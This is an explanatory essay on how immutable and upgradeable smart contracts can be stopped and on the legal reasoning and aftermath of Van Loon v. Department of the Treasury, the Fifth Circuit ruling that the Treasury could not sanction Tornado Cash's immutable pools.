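# Immutable smart contracts and legal liability: Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury and related cases

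## How a smart contract can be stopped, and where the law looks for control

A smart contract is a program stored at an address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized. It runs when someone sends it a transaction. Despite the name, it is not necessarily a legal contract. Programmers combine smart contracts into protocols, which offer services for trading, lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. Some smart contracts are immutable, meaning that nobody, including the programmers who wrote them, can change, pause or remove them.

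Immutable smart contracts are hard to fit into legal systems designed for things that somebody controls. In November 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the immutable contracts of Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals), because nobody can own or control them. Regulators, prosecutors and private plaintiffs have meanwhile pursued people who hold special keys to a protocol, run its website or profit from it. Together these cases suggest that if the power to stop a program makes its makers legally responsible for it, a cautious lawyer might advise them to build programs that nobody can stop. Whether the law works that way depends partly on what it means to be able to stop a program on a blockchain.

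### Accounts, transactions and code

Most of the disputes concern Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's public documentation, describes two types of account. An externally owned account has a private key, a long secret number used to sign messages, and whoever has the key controls the account. A contract account has no private key, and its code determines what happens to any money in it.

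A transaction is a message that the holder of a private key signs and sends to the network. It may send two ether (Ethereum's currency) to a friend, or it may call a function in a contract, such as "borrow" or "withdraw". The sender pays a fee for the computation. Validators, who have deposited their own ether as security, check the transaction, run the code and add the result to the ledger. One contract can call or even create another, but *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chain of calls always starts from an externally owned account, which is one controlled by a private key. A contract therefore does nothing unless someone calls it. There is also no central server to shut down, because the code runs on the network's computers, which its developers need not own.

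The code at a contract's address can never change, but the data the contract stores can, including users' balances, settings and the addresses of accounts with special rights. An off-switch is any power that someone keeps to stop a program, whether by pausing it, changing its code or disconnecting it. Because the code is fixed, developers have to write any off-switch into it before they publish it, and make the switch depend on stored data that a particular account can change later.

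### How developers build an off-switch

The simplest design stores one address as the contract's owner, and certain functions fail unless that address sent the transaction. Few developers write this check from scratch. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control*, part of the manual for a widely used library of contract code, describes ownership as the most common and basic form of access control. The private key to the owner's address is then an admin key, which gives its holder special powers over the contract. A more careful design assigns separate roles, so that one account can create tokens, for example, and another can only ban users.

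A contract with a pause function stores a flag that an authorised account can switch on. OpenZeppelin supplies a module for this, which it calls an emergency stop mechanism. The flag affects only the functions that the programmer has marked, so a lending contract can refuse new loans during a pause and still let people repay old ones.

A proxy gives its administrator far more power. It splits the service into two contracts. Users send their transactions to the proxy, which stores the data and the address of a second contract, the logic contract. The proxy runs the logic contract's code on the proxy's own data. To upgrade the service, the administrator publishes a new logic contract and replaces the stored address with the new contract's address. Users keep sending transactions to the same proxy, but different code now controls their money. The administrator can use this power to fix a bug,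 but also to make the proxy refuse every request or send the deposits elsewhere.

Strictly speaking, such an upgrade does not change any program. *Upgrading smart contracts*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, therefore distinguishes upgradeability from mutability. Lawyers use "mutable" more loosely. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals court's opinion on Tornado Cash, defined a mutable contract as one that some party or group manages and may change. The looser usage is more useful for questions of liability, because a depositor cares who can change the rules and hardly cares whether the change overwrites code or redirects a pointer. A mutable contract, then, is one that some person or group can change, pause or disconnect by any technique.

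Ebrahimi and colleagues examined all 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022 and classed 14.2% as proxies. About a third of the proxies allowed upgrades, so fewer than one contract in twenty was upgradeable through a proxy. The other proxies forward calls to a fixed address, often to save the cost of publishing the same code many times. The share of upgradeable contracts is a poor guide to how much of the money is under somebody's control, because it counts an abandoned experiment the same as a large lending protocol and leaves out contracts that have a pause function but no proxy.

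### Who holds the key

A contract can own another contract, so the owner need not be one person with one key. A multisig is a contract that acts only when enough of its signers approve, for example two out of three project leads. This protects users if one key is stolen or one signer is dishonest.

A timelock delays a change for a set period after the signers approve it, perhaps a few days, or perhaps months for a large upgrade. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money before it takes effect. In an emergency, however, the same delay prevents the developers from making a repair quickly.

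Control can also go to a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. The term has no settled definition, but it usually means a group that governs a protocol by votes of token holders. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) describes DAOs as organisations that a smart contract governs. In some designs the vote itself triggers the change, while in others the voters instruct a multisig, and human signers carry out the decision. At Balancer, an exchange protocol, token holders can vote to let further accounts pause trading, and the DAO's multisig then executes the vote. A lawyer can find a responsible person much more easily when a multisig is involved, because somebody with a key has to sign.

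Who holds the keys affects how fast anyone can act. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 52 emergency interventions whose timing and outcome they could verify. Where a fixed set of key holders could act, the median time to containment was about 30 minutes. Councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks. These times are not directly comparable, because only five of the 52 cases involved a vote, and most of those concerned recovering money after the damage. Even half an hour is too slow for some thefts, since an attacker can empty a contract in a single transaction.

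### Giving up control

An owner can give up control of a contract by calling a function that replaces the owner's address with the zero address, to which nobody holds a key. OpenZeppelin's *Ownership*, the reference page for that function, warns that nobody can use the owner-only functions afterwards. Developers often do this after an initial period of central management.

Giving up ownership this way is irreversible because only the current owner can appoint a new one, and the contract no longer has an owner. Nobody can edit the code to let someone back in, and nobody can realistically find a key that fits the zero address. An ordinary account's address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of its public key, so finding a key for one particular address by trial and error would take about 2^160 attempts.

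Renouncing an address removes only the powers that address held. If another account can redirect the proxy or holds a separate pausing role, the contract is still mutable, even if its makers say otherwise. Ruling this out requires reading every privileged function. If only the owner can lift a pause, and the owner renounces while the contract is paused, it stays paused permanently.

Even when a contract has no privileged functions left, people other than its makers can interfere with it, because "immutable" describes only what anyone can do through the contract itself. Some issuers can freeze their tokens wherever they are held. Elem and Talmon report that the issuer Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company in January 2026. The people who run a network can also agree to override its ledger, as Ethereum's did in 2016 after a thief drained an investment fund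 called The DAO. Such an override takes the cooperation of a whole network, so a developer cannot perform one alone, even under a court order.

Some developers set their power to expire instead of renouncing it. Balancer traditionally allowed its trading pools to be paused only during their first six months. *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to Balancer's token holders, argued that a pause across the affected pools could have prevented any losses from a 2023 hack. It proposed a four-year window for new pools, and presented this as a move away from "truly unstoppable pools". An emergency multisig would control the pause, and users would still be able to withdraw while it was in effect.

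The same attack soon hit both designs. In November 2025 thieves drained more than $100 million from Balancer. One security firm estimated the loss at about $128 million, according to Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). Balancer said in a statement reported by FXStreet (2025) that many of the pools were "outside the pause window". Elem and Talmon report that the attack succeeded in older pools whose window had closed, but that the team paused newer ones and contained the loss. This is a clear example of how the power to pause a contract can limit losses. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reports that the company behind Balancer announced the following March that it was winding down, though the protocol was to continue without it.

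### One lending contract, before and after

A hypothetical example shows which powers developers lose by renouncing ownership of a contract and which they keep. Three developers publish a lending contract. Depositors put in 1,000 ether, and borrowers can take loans against collateral. The code sends a small fee on every loan to the developers' account. It also lets the owner block new loans, and the developers hold the owner's key. They cannot upgrade the code. Most users reach the contract through its front end, the developers' website, but anyone with the right software can send it transactions directly.

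A researcher then tells the developers about a flaw that lets a borrower count the same collateral twice and so take other people's deposits. With the key, the developers send one transaction. The contract checks that the sender matches the stored owner and sets the flag. After that, every loan request fails, and depositors can withdraw their funds in an orderly way.

Suppose instead that they had renounced ownership of the contract a month earlier. The same transaction, signed with the same key, fails because the stored owner is now the zero address. They can warn depositors, but a public warning also alerts thieves.

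| What the developers can do | With the pause key | After renouncing it |
|---|---|---|
| Block new loans in the contract | Yes | No |
| Repair the faulty code | No | No |
| Run, change or close the front end | Yes | Yes |
| Collect the fee | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a replacement and urge users to move | Yes | Yes |

Only the top row differs. The developers still have a business after renouncing control, and the service will look the same to most of their users.

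Something similar happened in February 2025 to Liquity, a lending protocol on Ethereum whose team held no administrative role over it. On 12 February the team announced a potential problem in the Stability Pool, one part of the protocol's second version, and urged depositors to close their positions. Liquity's *V2 Redeployment Updates* (2025) reports that the team confirmed the flaw a day later and, as of 13 February, knew of no user who had lost money. The team then corrected the code, put it through further audits and a five-week contest in which more than 800 researchers looked for errors, and launched the replacement on 19 May. Other teams had been preparing copies of the protocol, and those with mutable copies could patch them in place, but Liquity's own users had to close their positions and move to the new version.

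### Where control matters in law

A lawyer who wants to act against an immutable smart contract, or to defend the people who wrote it, has to ask whether there is something the state can seize or block, whether someone performed a regulated act, and whether a court can order anyone to act. Control over the contract matters to each question in a different way.

Sanctions largely target property. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block property in which foreign persons have an interest, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the blocking. Control matters here because it is hard to call something property if nobody can own it or keep others away from it. But the code is only one thing that might count as property. In the lending example, the fees in the developers' account look like ordinary property whether or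 not there is a pause key.

Much financial regulation applies to conduct instead. In the United States, a business that moves money for others must register as a money transmitter, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives markets. Control is evidence of who is running the service, which is why admin keys to the bZx trading protocol mattered in a CFTC case, but a person may have done the regulated act without having control. Publishing the code, operating the front end and taking the fee are all conduct, and renouncing a key does not undo what a developer has already done.

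Court orders govern future conduct, so their effect here depends almost entirely on control. An order to pause a contract achieves nothing unless it reaches someone who holds the key. Holding the key also carries a risk. When Balancer's developers proposed their four-year window, they warned that outsiders might coerce the DAO or its signers into pausing the pools and then revoke everyone else's right to restart them. Once the key is renounced, neither thieves nor judges can use it to force a pause. A judge could still order the three developers in the example to close their website, but the contract would continue lending to anyone who sent it a transaction.

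## The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in Van Loon

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned whether a program that nobody controls is property that the Treasury can block. The answer depended on how Tornado Cash worked and what control its developers had given up. Judge Willett spent more than a third of the opinion on background and facts before turning to the law.

### How a pool hides a payment

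Ethereum's ledger is public. According to *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (2023), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, anyone who links an address to a person may be able to see that person's entire transaction history, and the data stays available for when analysis improves. A shop that accepts a payment in ether can look up the customer's balance and past payments.

Tornado Cash launched in August 2019, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions*. Its core is a set of pools, each a smart contract that accepts deposits of one fixed size. In Willett's example, a person sends 100 ether to the 100-ether pool and later withdraws 100 ether to a different address. If she is the pool's only user, anyone can link the two payments. If five people have deposited, any of them could have made the withdrawal, and with thousands of users it is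 very hard to trace. The fixed size matters because a deposit and withdrawal of an unusual amount, such as 93.7 ether, would be easy to match.

The pool has to pay the right person without identifying her deposit. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that brought its own lawsuit over the sanctions, describes the steps. The user's computer generates a long secret number, the deposit note. She sends the pool a hash of the note, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original, and the pool adds the hash to a public list. To withdraw, she submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows a note matching some entry on the list without revealing which one. She also submits a hash of one half of the note, which the pool records so that she cannot withdraw the same deposit twice. Code known as the verifier checks the proof, and if it is valid, the pool sends the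 ether without any human approval.

Withdrawing costs a network fee, and a fresh address has no ether to pay it. Sending ether there from an old address would recreate the link. Third parties called relayers therefore submit withdrawals for users, pay the network fee, and deduct that fee and their own from the amount withdrawn. In Willett's simplified example, with a network fee of 1 ether and a relayer's fee of 2, the user receives 97 of her 100 ether. The relayer never has custody of her money, because the pool's code sends it only to the address she chose.

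Revenue from relayers passes through a contract separate from the pools. To join the relayer registry, a relayer must lock up some TORN, a token that the developers introduced after the pools had become immutable. The registry collects a fee on most relayed withdrawals and pays it to TORN holders who have locked their tokens in a governance contract. Holders must also lock tokens there to vote in the Tornado Cash DAO, and most have never locked any. The DAO can change the registry and add new features, but it has no power over the pools.

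### What happened in May 2020

Coin Center explains that many of the pools originally had an operator, an address that could replace the verifier and pass the operator role to another address. The operator could trap all the deposits by installing a verifier that rejected every proof, or take them by installing one that accepted every proof. CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) reported that in the first version the developers kept control over users' funds through a multisig.

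An early version of the code also let the operator refuse new deposits if someone discovered a vulnerability. The developers deleted that function in a revision of their public code, Tornado Cash's *remove toggleDeposits*. They had some experience with such a switch. According to Coin Center, the operator of the oldest mixer contract had disabled that contract by October 2019.

Willett wrote that this control ended in 2020, when the developers held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 users and at least twenty contracts became irreversibly immutable. He described this as a single event, but the technical sources describe two separate steps.

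The ceremony generated numbers that the proof system needs. L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*, a page from a site that analyses Ethereum projects, explains that producing these numbers involves secret data, which anyone who kept it could use to forge proofs. In a mixer, a forged proof would let its maker withdraw money that other people had deposited. The usual protection is to have many people each add some randomness and then destroy their share of the secret. Tornado Cash collected 1,114 contributions over ten days. An attacker would have had to compromise every participant, as The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) noted. The contributors' role gave them no power over the pools that they could give up.

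The developers gave up control after the ceremony, which finished on 10 May 2020. Three days later, The Block reported that the team still meant to check that everything worked before making the system impossible to modify. CoinDesk reported the final contract update on 18 May. In that update, the operator installed in each pool a verifier built from the ceremony's results, then transferred its role to the zero address. Comments in Tornado Cash's code say that the operator's rights should go to the zero address after the ceremony, so the developers had planned this order from early on.

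Coin Center lists twenty immutable pools among the addresses that OFAC first sanctioned. Only twelve of them became immutable because an operator gave up its role, and the other eight never had an operator. OFAC also listed ten outdated contracts that still had an operator. Half of these had never received a deposit, and Coin Center thinks the developers overlooked most of the ten.

The confusion does not undermine the ruling, because a pool whose operator is the zero address has no operator, regardless of the ceremony. L2BEAT likewise finds no administrator, pause function or upgrade path in the core pools. But the opinion gives the impression that over a thousand volunteers made the pools immutable, when the operator needed only two function calls per pool. The ceremony still mattered to control, because anyone who had kept the whole secret could have emptied the pools even after the operator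 was gone.

Roman Storm, one of the founders, told CoinDesk that the developers could now be held legally responsible for little because the code executes itself. The same article reported a warning from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, that mixers such as Tornado Cash could meet the definition of a money transmitter. US prosecutors later charged Storm.

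### The sanctions and the six users

On 8 August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons, naming the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. It did so because North Korea's Lazarus Group, a hacking group it had already sanctioned, had been laundering stolen cryptocurrency through mixers to help pay for the country's weapons programmes. After one theft of more than $600 million, the thieves' main address sent 2,001 ether to a second address, which sent 2,000 of it to Tornado Cash in batches of 100. The Treasury alleged that the Lazarus Group had laundered more than $455 million through Tornado Cash, according to *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* by Levin, McDonald and colleagues. OFAC never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

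OFAC withdrew this designation on 8 November 2022 and issued a new one the same day. The new version added a ground specific to North Korea and described Tornado Cash as an organisation that operated through its DAO. It also added 53 addresses, but Coin Center found no code or money on Ethereum at 26 of them. Seven of those 26 matched contracts on other blockchains, and the other 19 seemed to belong to a test network where the currency has no value. Some of the mistakes were probably clerical, but they suggest that a list of people and their property is hard to apply to a collection of programs.

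Under the sanctions, Americans could still read the code, discuss it and teach with it, but they could not use it to make transactions. People with ether in the pools could ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw it.

Six Tornado Cash users sued. Tyler Almeida had used it to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale had used it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Joseph Van Loon wanted to run a blockchain service without attracting attackers, Nate Welch wanted to avoid harassment, and Alexander Fisher had used it in developing code for Ethereum. The opinion gives no separate account of Preston Van Loon's reasons. Almeida, Welch and Van Loon also said their ether was stuck in a pool.

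Because IEEPA's blocking power covers only property in which foreigners have an interest, the users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the immutable pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The users needed to win on only one of these points.

### Why the district court sided with the Treasury

In August 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023), ruled for the Treasury on every claim. Judge Robert Pitman applied a deferential standard, under which an agency's application of its own regulations in national security matters prevails unless it is plainly inconsistent with them. OFAC's regulations define property by a long list that includes money, ships, patents, "services of any nature whatsoever" and "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Pitman therefore had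 to decide only whether OFAC could plausibly place a pool somewhere on that list, not whether a pool was property in any ordinary sense.

Pitman treated the smart contracts as unilateral contracts. A unilateral contract is an offer that people accept by doing something, as when a poster promises a reward for finding a lost dog. Tornado Cash had published and advertised its code so that people would use it, and Pitman regarded this as an offer to provide a service. The users had compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which carries out a fixed task without human help. He replied that vending machines are examples of unilateral contracts. He thought the smart contracts' immutability made no difference.

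The district court found that an association of the founders, the developers and the DAO held the property. They had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set the terms on which relayers earned money. Many TORN holders had never voted, but the same is true of many shareholders. The association's interest in the pools was its fee revenue, which was neither hypothetical nor remote because almost 84% of transactions used a relayer. OFAC's regulations covered an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect".

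The users objected that if the government could block abstract and ownerless code, it could forbid any intangible idea. Pitman called this argument circular because it assumed the code was ownerless, which was the point in dispute.

The parties meant somewhat different things by "Tornado Cash". The Treasury saw it as an organisation that ran a mixing service and used the pools as equipment, while the users saw it as the software, with everything else optional. The district court took the Treasury's view and considered the operation as a whole. The Fifth Circuit considered the pools by themselves, which explains much of the difference between the two decisions.

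### The argument from ownership

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, reversed the decision on 26 November 2024. Five months earlier the Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, which ended the practice of deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear. Willett therefore looked for the best reading of "property", and it was no longer enough for OFAC's reading to be permissible. His main argument was short:

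1. IEEPA does not define property, so the word has the ordinary meaning it had when Congress passed the statute in 1977. Property is whatever someone can own.
2. Ownership need not be absolute, but it requires some dominion over a thing. One of its most essential parts is the right to exclude other people.
3. Nobody can change, remove or disconnect the immutable pools, so nobody can exclude anyone from using them.
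4. The pools are therefore incapable of being owned, and they are not property.

Coin Center's *Exactly how Tornado Cash works and what that means for the sanction*, written within weeks of the first designation, had already argued that the addresses and the software behind them were not property in which a foreigner has an interest.

The loss of deference mattered a good deal because Pitman had upheld OFAC's definition without asking whether it was the best one. But *Loper Bright* left an exception for terms that Congress expressly authorises an agency to define, and IEEPA lets the President issue definitions. Willett acknowledged in a footnote that the exception might apply, but avoided deciding the question by arguing that the pools would fail OFAC's definition too. Another court could give more weight to the delegation and reach a different result. If anything, the trend is toward judges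 interpreting IEEPA for themselves. Washburn Law's *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026) records that the Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs that the President imposed under the same statute, although that case concerned a different power and did not depend on what counts as property.

Hardly anyone disputes that property must be ownable. The 1979 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined property as everything that "is or may be the subject of ownership", and the Treasury's own brief used similar words. The inference from control to ownership is more open to dispute.

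### Out of control, or impossible to own?

Something without an owner can still be property in the court's sense if it can be owned. A wild fox has no owner until a hunter catches it, and an abandoned bicycle has none until someone takes it home. The argument that the pools are not property would therefore fail if they were only unowned at the moment.

The pools differ from the bicycle because nobody can take control of them. The operator role belongs to an address without a key, and the code provides no other means of control. These technical facts support the court well on this point. They also show that ownability, as the court understood it, can end. In May 2020 the operator of twelve pools could still have redirected everyone's deposits, which is surely "some dominion", but a few minutes later no one could.

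People can lose control of a thing and still own it, though. A company still has title to a satellite that stops responding to commands. The developers' case looks more like abandonment, because they gave up control on purpose and announced it to the press. Abandonment would explain why they no longer own the pools, but the conclusion that the pools are not property at all also depends on the fact that nobody else can take control of them.

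The more serious gap in the reasoning is between having a right to exclude others and being able to do it. The Supreme Court decisions that Willett quoted call the *right* to exclude one of the most essential parts of property, and the law professor Thomas Merrill, whom he also cited, called it indispensable. The evidence about Tornado Cash concerned what people are *able* to do. When a song leaks onto the internet, the songwriter cannot stop strangers from copying it, and nobody can recall the copies. She still owns the copyright, and a court can order people to stop and make them pay damages. If a legal right is enough for her to own the copyright, the fact that nobody can switch off a pool does not settle whether anyone can own one.

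Wyczik (2023), in *The Property Law of Crypto Tokens*, draws on the same comparison and argues that crypto-assets are closer to intellectual property than to physical media because they are intangible and resist deletion. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, counted a program's resistance to removal as evidence that it was not property. But Wyczik is writing about tokens, which normally have a holder whose private key prevents anyone else from spending them, and no one has that position with respect to a pool.

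Willett's argument about ownership answers the comparison with patents and copyrights better than his remarks about unplugging do. He wrote that someone owns the legal protections a patent or copyright gives, and that nobody has anything like that in the pools. This seems right, because no statute gives the developers or the DAO a right to keep others out of a published pool. But this argument makes the result depend on which rights the law has created, and Congress could create new ones. The court emphasised a different reason, that nobody can stop the software.

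The court also relied on the fact that the pools kept running after the sanctions, so the North Korean hackers could still collect their money. Anyone could also send ether from Tornado Cash to a stranger's address without asking, so recipients might break the law without knowing it. These are good criticisms of the policy but weak evidence about whether the pools are property. Sanctions work by forbidding people to deal with something, and a blocked oil tanker that keeps sailing between foreign ports is still property.

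The sanctions did deter people from using Tornado Cash. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) examined transactions on Ethereum and two other blockchains and found that volume, user diversity and overall use all fell sharply after August 2022 and stayed low. Activity recovered only partly after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A mixer hides each person's transactions among those of other users, so driving away law-abiding users also makes it less useful to thieves. Sanctions could therefore weaken the pools without changing the code, but they also harmed people like Almeida.

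Steven A. Levy, in *A Decision with Important Implications for Bitcoin*, argues that the court's reasoning applies directly to the Bitcoin network. Nobody controls Bitcoin or can keep others from using it, so by that reasoning it is not property and OFAC cannot ban it under IEEPA. Levy welcomes this as reassurance for Bitcoin's supporters, but a critic might take it as a sign that the court's premise is too broad.

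I think the result is less strange than it sounds if one separates the network from the coins.

 

Bitcoin is easy to own, even if the network is not, because a person who holds the key to some coins can keep everyone else from spending them. The ether in a Tornado Cash pool is also easy to own. The person with the deposit note can withdraw her 100 ether whenever she likes, although Willett wrote in passing that no one can control it. OFAC could therefore still treat the Lazarus Group's deposits as the property of a sanctioned group, though it had no practical way to seize them.

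### Whether profit is enough

The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools and so had an interest in them, as an inventor has in a patent. This argument had persuaded the district court.

Willett answered that the Treasury was mixing up two requirements. Under IEEPA, something must be property and a foreigner must have an interest in it, and a profit is relevant only to the interest. He also rejected the factual claim, because the fees came through the mutable relayer registry and the pools themselves paid their creators nothing. The Treasury had offered no evidence that any foreign national had locked up TORN to collect fees, or that the designated entity, as distinct from individual token holders, had received any. In any case, the Treasury had not given this justification in the memorandum that supported its decision, and courts generally do not let agencies add reasons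 later.

The factual reply is a little too simple. Without the pools, nobody would pay relayers to withdraw money from them, so the income depended on the pools even though another contract collected it. The logical reply is stronger. A café may owe all its profits to the public beach next to it without owning the beach. The users had made a similar point about a power company that profits from hot weather. Pitman correctly replied that the company owns its equipment and transmission rights, but for Tornado Cash, the registry and the fees seem closer to that equipment than the pools do.

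Earning a profit from something does not make it property, though the profit itself may be property, like the fees in the lending example. Willett expressly took no position on whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools or was an entity.

### Contracts with one party and services without labour

The court could have relied on the ordinary meaning of property alone, but it also considered OFAC's definition, which lists types of property. It first reasoned that because money, mortgages, merchandise and debts are all things that people own, the list's references to "contracts", "services" and "any other property" must also mean things that can be owned.

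Willett held that the pools were not contracts because a contract needs at least two parties. The operator of a mutable mixer can offer to mix deposits, a user can accept by sending ether, and the operator then performs the bargain. A user of an immutable pool deals only with software. State laws that recognise agreements carried out by smart contract did not help the Treasury, because those agreements still require two willing parties who use software to perform their deal.

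The court then turned to the vending machine comparison. A vending machine's owner can restock, move, unplug or destroy it, and can withdraw the offer of snacks by switching it off. Tornado Cash could do none of this with the immutable smart contracts, and could not have kept the Lazarus Group out even if it had wanted to. The court reasoned that if the developers had ever made an offer, they revoked it when they made the code immutable.

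The court's point about revocation is odd. Someone who leaves a vending machine permanently on, with no way to turn it off, has not withdrawn the offer to sell snacks, since the machine continues to dispense them. Contract law also recognises offers that their makers cannot withdraw, such as options, so an inability to revoke does not by itself mean that there is no party. The court's conclusion is easier to defend on other grounds. A user who deposits in a pool pays the developers nothing, and they promise her nothing that they could later fail to do, so it is difficult to say what she would sue them for under the supposed contract if the pool did not pay out.

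Willett relied on a dictionary that defines a service as human effort, such as labour, skill or advice. He reasoned that a pool involves no human effort and does nothing until a user prompts it, so it is a tool that people use in providing a service. He wrote that the pool gives the depositor a withdrawal key, but Coin Center explains that the depositor's own computer creates it. This correction supports his argument, because it means the pool does even less than he described.

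The court's emphasis on human effort may be too strict as a general test for a service. An automatic car wash has no attendant, but most people would still say that its owner provides a service. The owner maintains the machine and is responsible for it, whereas no one does this for the pools. The registry, the website and the relayers did have people behind them. If OFAC had targeted what those people did, the argument about tools would have helped the users much less. Willett added that a client may own a right to a lawyer's services without owning the lawyer, so even if mixing were a service, people with rights to it would not own the pools.

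### Mutable contracts and the cost of the ruling

The court treated mutable contracts differently. Willett wrote that some smart contracts can be owned, in the sense that developers can create new ones and disconnect old mutable ones. If OFAC sanctioned a mutable contract and the developers chose to comply, they could make it unusable for everyone on Ethereum. The power to disconnect a contract is thus a large part of what makes it ownable and therefore subject to sanctions.

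How much power this takes is unclear. In discussing contracts, Willett equated a mutable mixer with one that is "controllable or custodial", and imagined an operator who is always handling the ether. The original Tornado Cash operator came close to that, since it could have released every deposit by installing a new verifier. A developer who can only refuse new deposits has no custody of any funds. The court required "some dominion" but did not say whether the power to pause a contract is enough.

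Lawyers noted that the decision leaves OFAC able to sanction much else. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so their mutable contracts could well be property. Levin and colleagues similarly conclude that the reasoning does not explicitly extend to mutable contracts. For example, the Tornado Cash DAO could change its relayer registry by a vote, and the court did not decide whether OFAC could block the registry when it ruled that OFAC could not block the pools.

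Willett readily recognised the "real-world downsides" of putting uncontrollable technology beyond OFAC's authority, and called the government's worries about hackers legitimate. But Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977, before the modern internet, and he thought only Congress could fix the gaps in it. A court had to uphold the bargain Congress had struck, or "mis-struck". The panel sent the case back with instructions to grant the users partial summary judgment.

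## What followed the ruling and what it leaves open

After the case returned to the district court, the Treasury tried to end it without a judgment, and the two sides spent the spring of 2025 arguing over whether it could. The outcome of this procedural dispute affected how easily OFAC could put Tornado Cash back on its sanctions list.

### From delisting to judgment

The ruling changed nothing for users at first. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) noted that the smart contracts stayed on the sanctions list until the district court acted, and that the government could still appeal to the Supreme Court. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, the Treasury under President Trump chose not to appeal. On 18 March 2025, the Treasury asked Judge Pitman to pause the case while OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list.

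According to *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025), the Treasury argued in its motion that delisting would give the users everything they were entitled to, leaving the court nothing to decide. It also stressed that the Fifth Circuit's holding covered immutable contracts, not mutable ones, and that the judges had not decided whether OFAC could designate Tornado Cash as an entity. Neither point would matter much to an agency that had given up on sanctioning protocols. Greenbacker and colleagues thought OFAC was trying to preserve its discretion for later cases.

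On 21 March 2025, OFAC removed the whole Tornado Cash entry from its sanctions list, including the website and the mutable contracts, although the Fifth Circuit had ruled only on the immutable ones (OFAC, 2025). Roman Semenov, a founder whom OFAC had sanctioned separately in 2023, stayed on the list with eight Ethereum addresses. OFAC dropped the cybercrime ground for his listing and kept the North Korean one. The Treasury promised to keep monitoring transactions that might benefit North Korea and warned Americans to be careful about them (WorldECR, 2025).

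The same day, government lawyers told Pitman in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) that "this matter is now moot", meaning that there was no longer a live dispute for a federal court to decide. The users objected three days later. A defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was sued for, because it could start again once the case is over. The Treasury had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone.

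Pitman, who had upheld the sanctions in 2023, agreed with the users at the end of April. L33tz's *Court Bans Treasury From Sanctioning Tornado Cash* quotes his complaint that the Treasury called the delisting a matter of "discretion" when the Fifth Circuit's order had required it. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* reports that he held the designation "unlawful and therefore set aside" and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

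### What the judgment prevents

If Pitman had dismissed the case as moot, the Fifth Circuit's opinion would still have bound federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But no order would have required OFAC to keep the pools off its list, and anyone who objected to a new listing would have had to sue again. The six users filed their suit in September 2022, according to DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions*, and took more than two and a half years to win it. With a judgment in place, officials who enforced the old designation would be disobeying a court.

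The judgment seems narrower than some of the news coverage suggested. DL News reported that the government cannot sanction the protocol again, but the language Bitcoinist quotes bars the Treasury only from enforcing the existing designation. If OFAC assembled new evidence, named the DAO, and listed only its relayer registry and governance contract, that would be a different designation of contracts on which the Fifth Circuit did not rule. Opponents would probably need a new lawsuit to stop it. Pitman also declined to say what the ruling means for other protocols, writing that how future courts apply it to other agency decisions "is not the issue before this Court".

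In another respect, the judgment goes further than the opinion it carries out. Fintech and Digital Assets had interpreted the Fifth Circuit's decision as leaving the designation of Tornado Cash itself in place, because the judges did not decide whether it was an entity. Pitman set aside the designation without limiting his order to the pools. The Treasury had little reason to contest this because it had already delisted everything, but a government lawyer in a later case could fairly argue that no appeals court has explained why the rest of the designation was unlawful.

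### The Florida case and later developments

A ruling from a second appeals court might have settled more of the legal questions. Coin Center lost its suit, *Coin Center v. Yellen*, in a federal court in Florida in 2023 and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. If that court had sided with the Treasury, the two circuits would have disagreed, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts.

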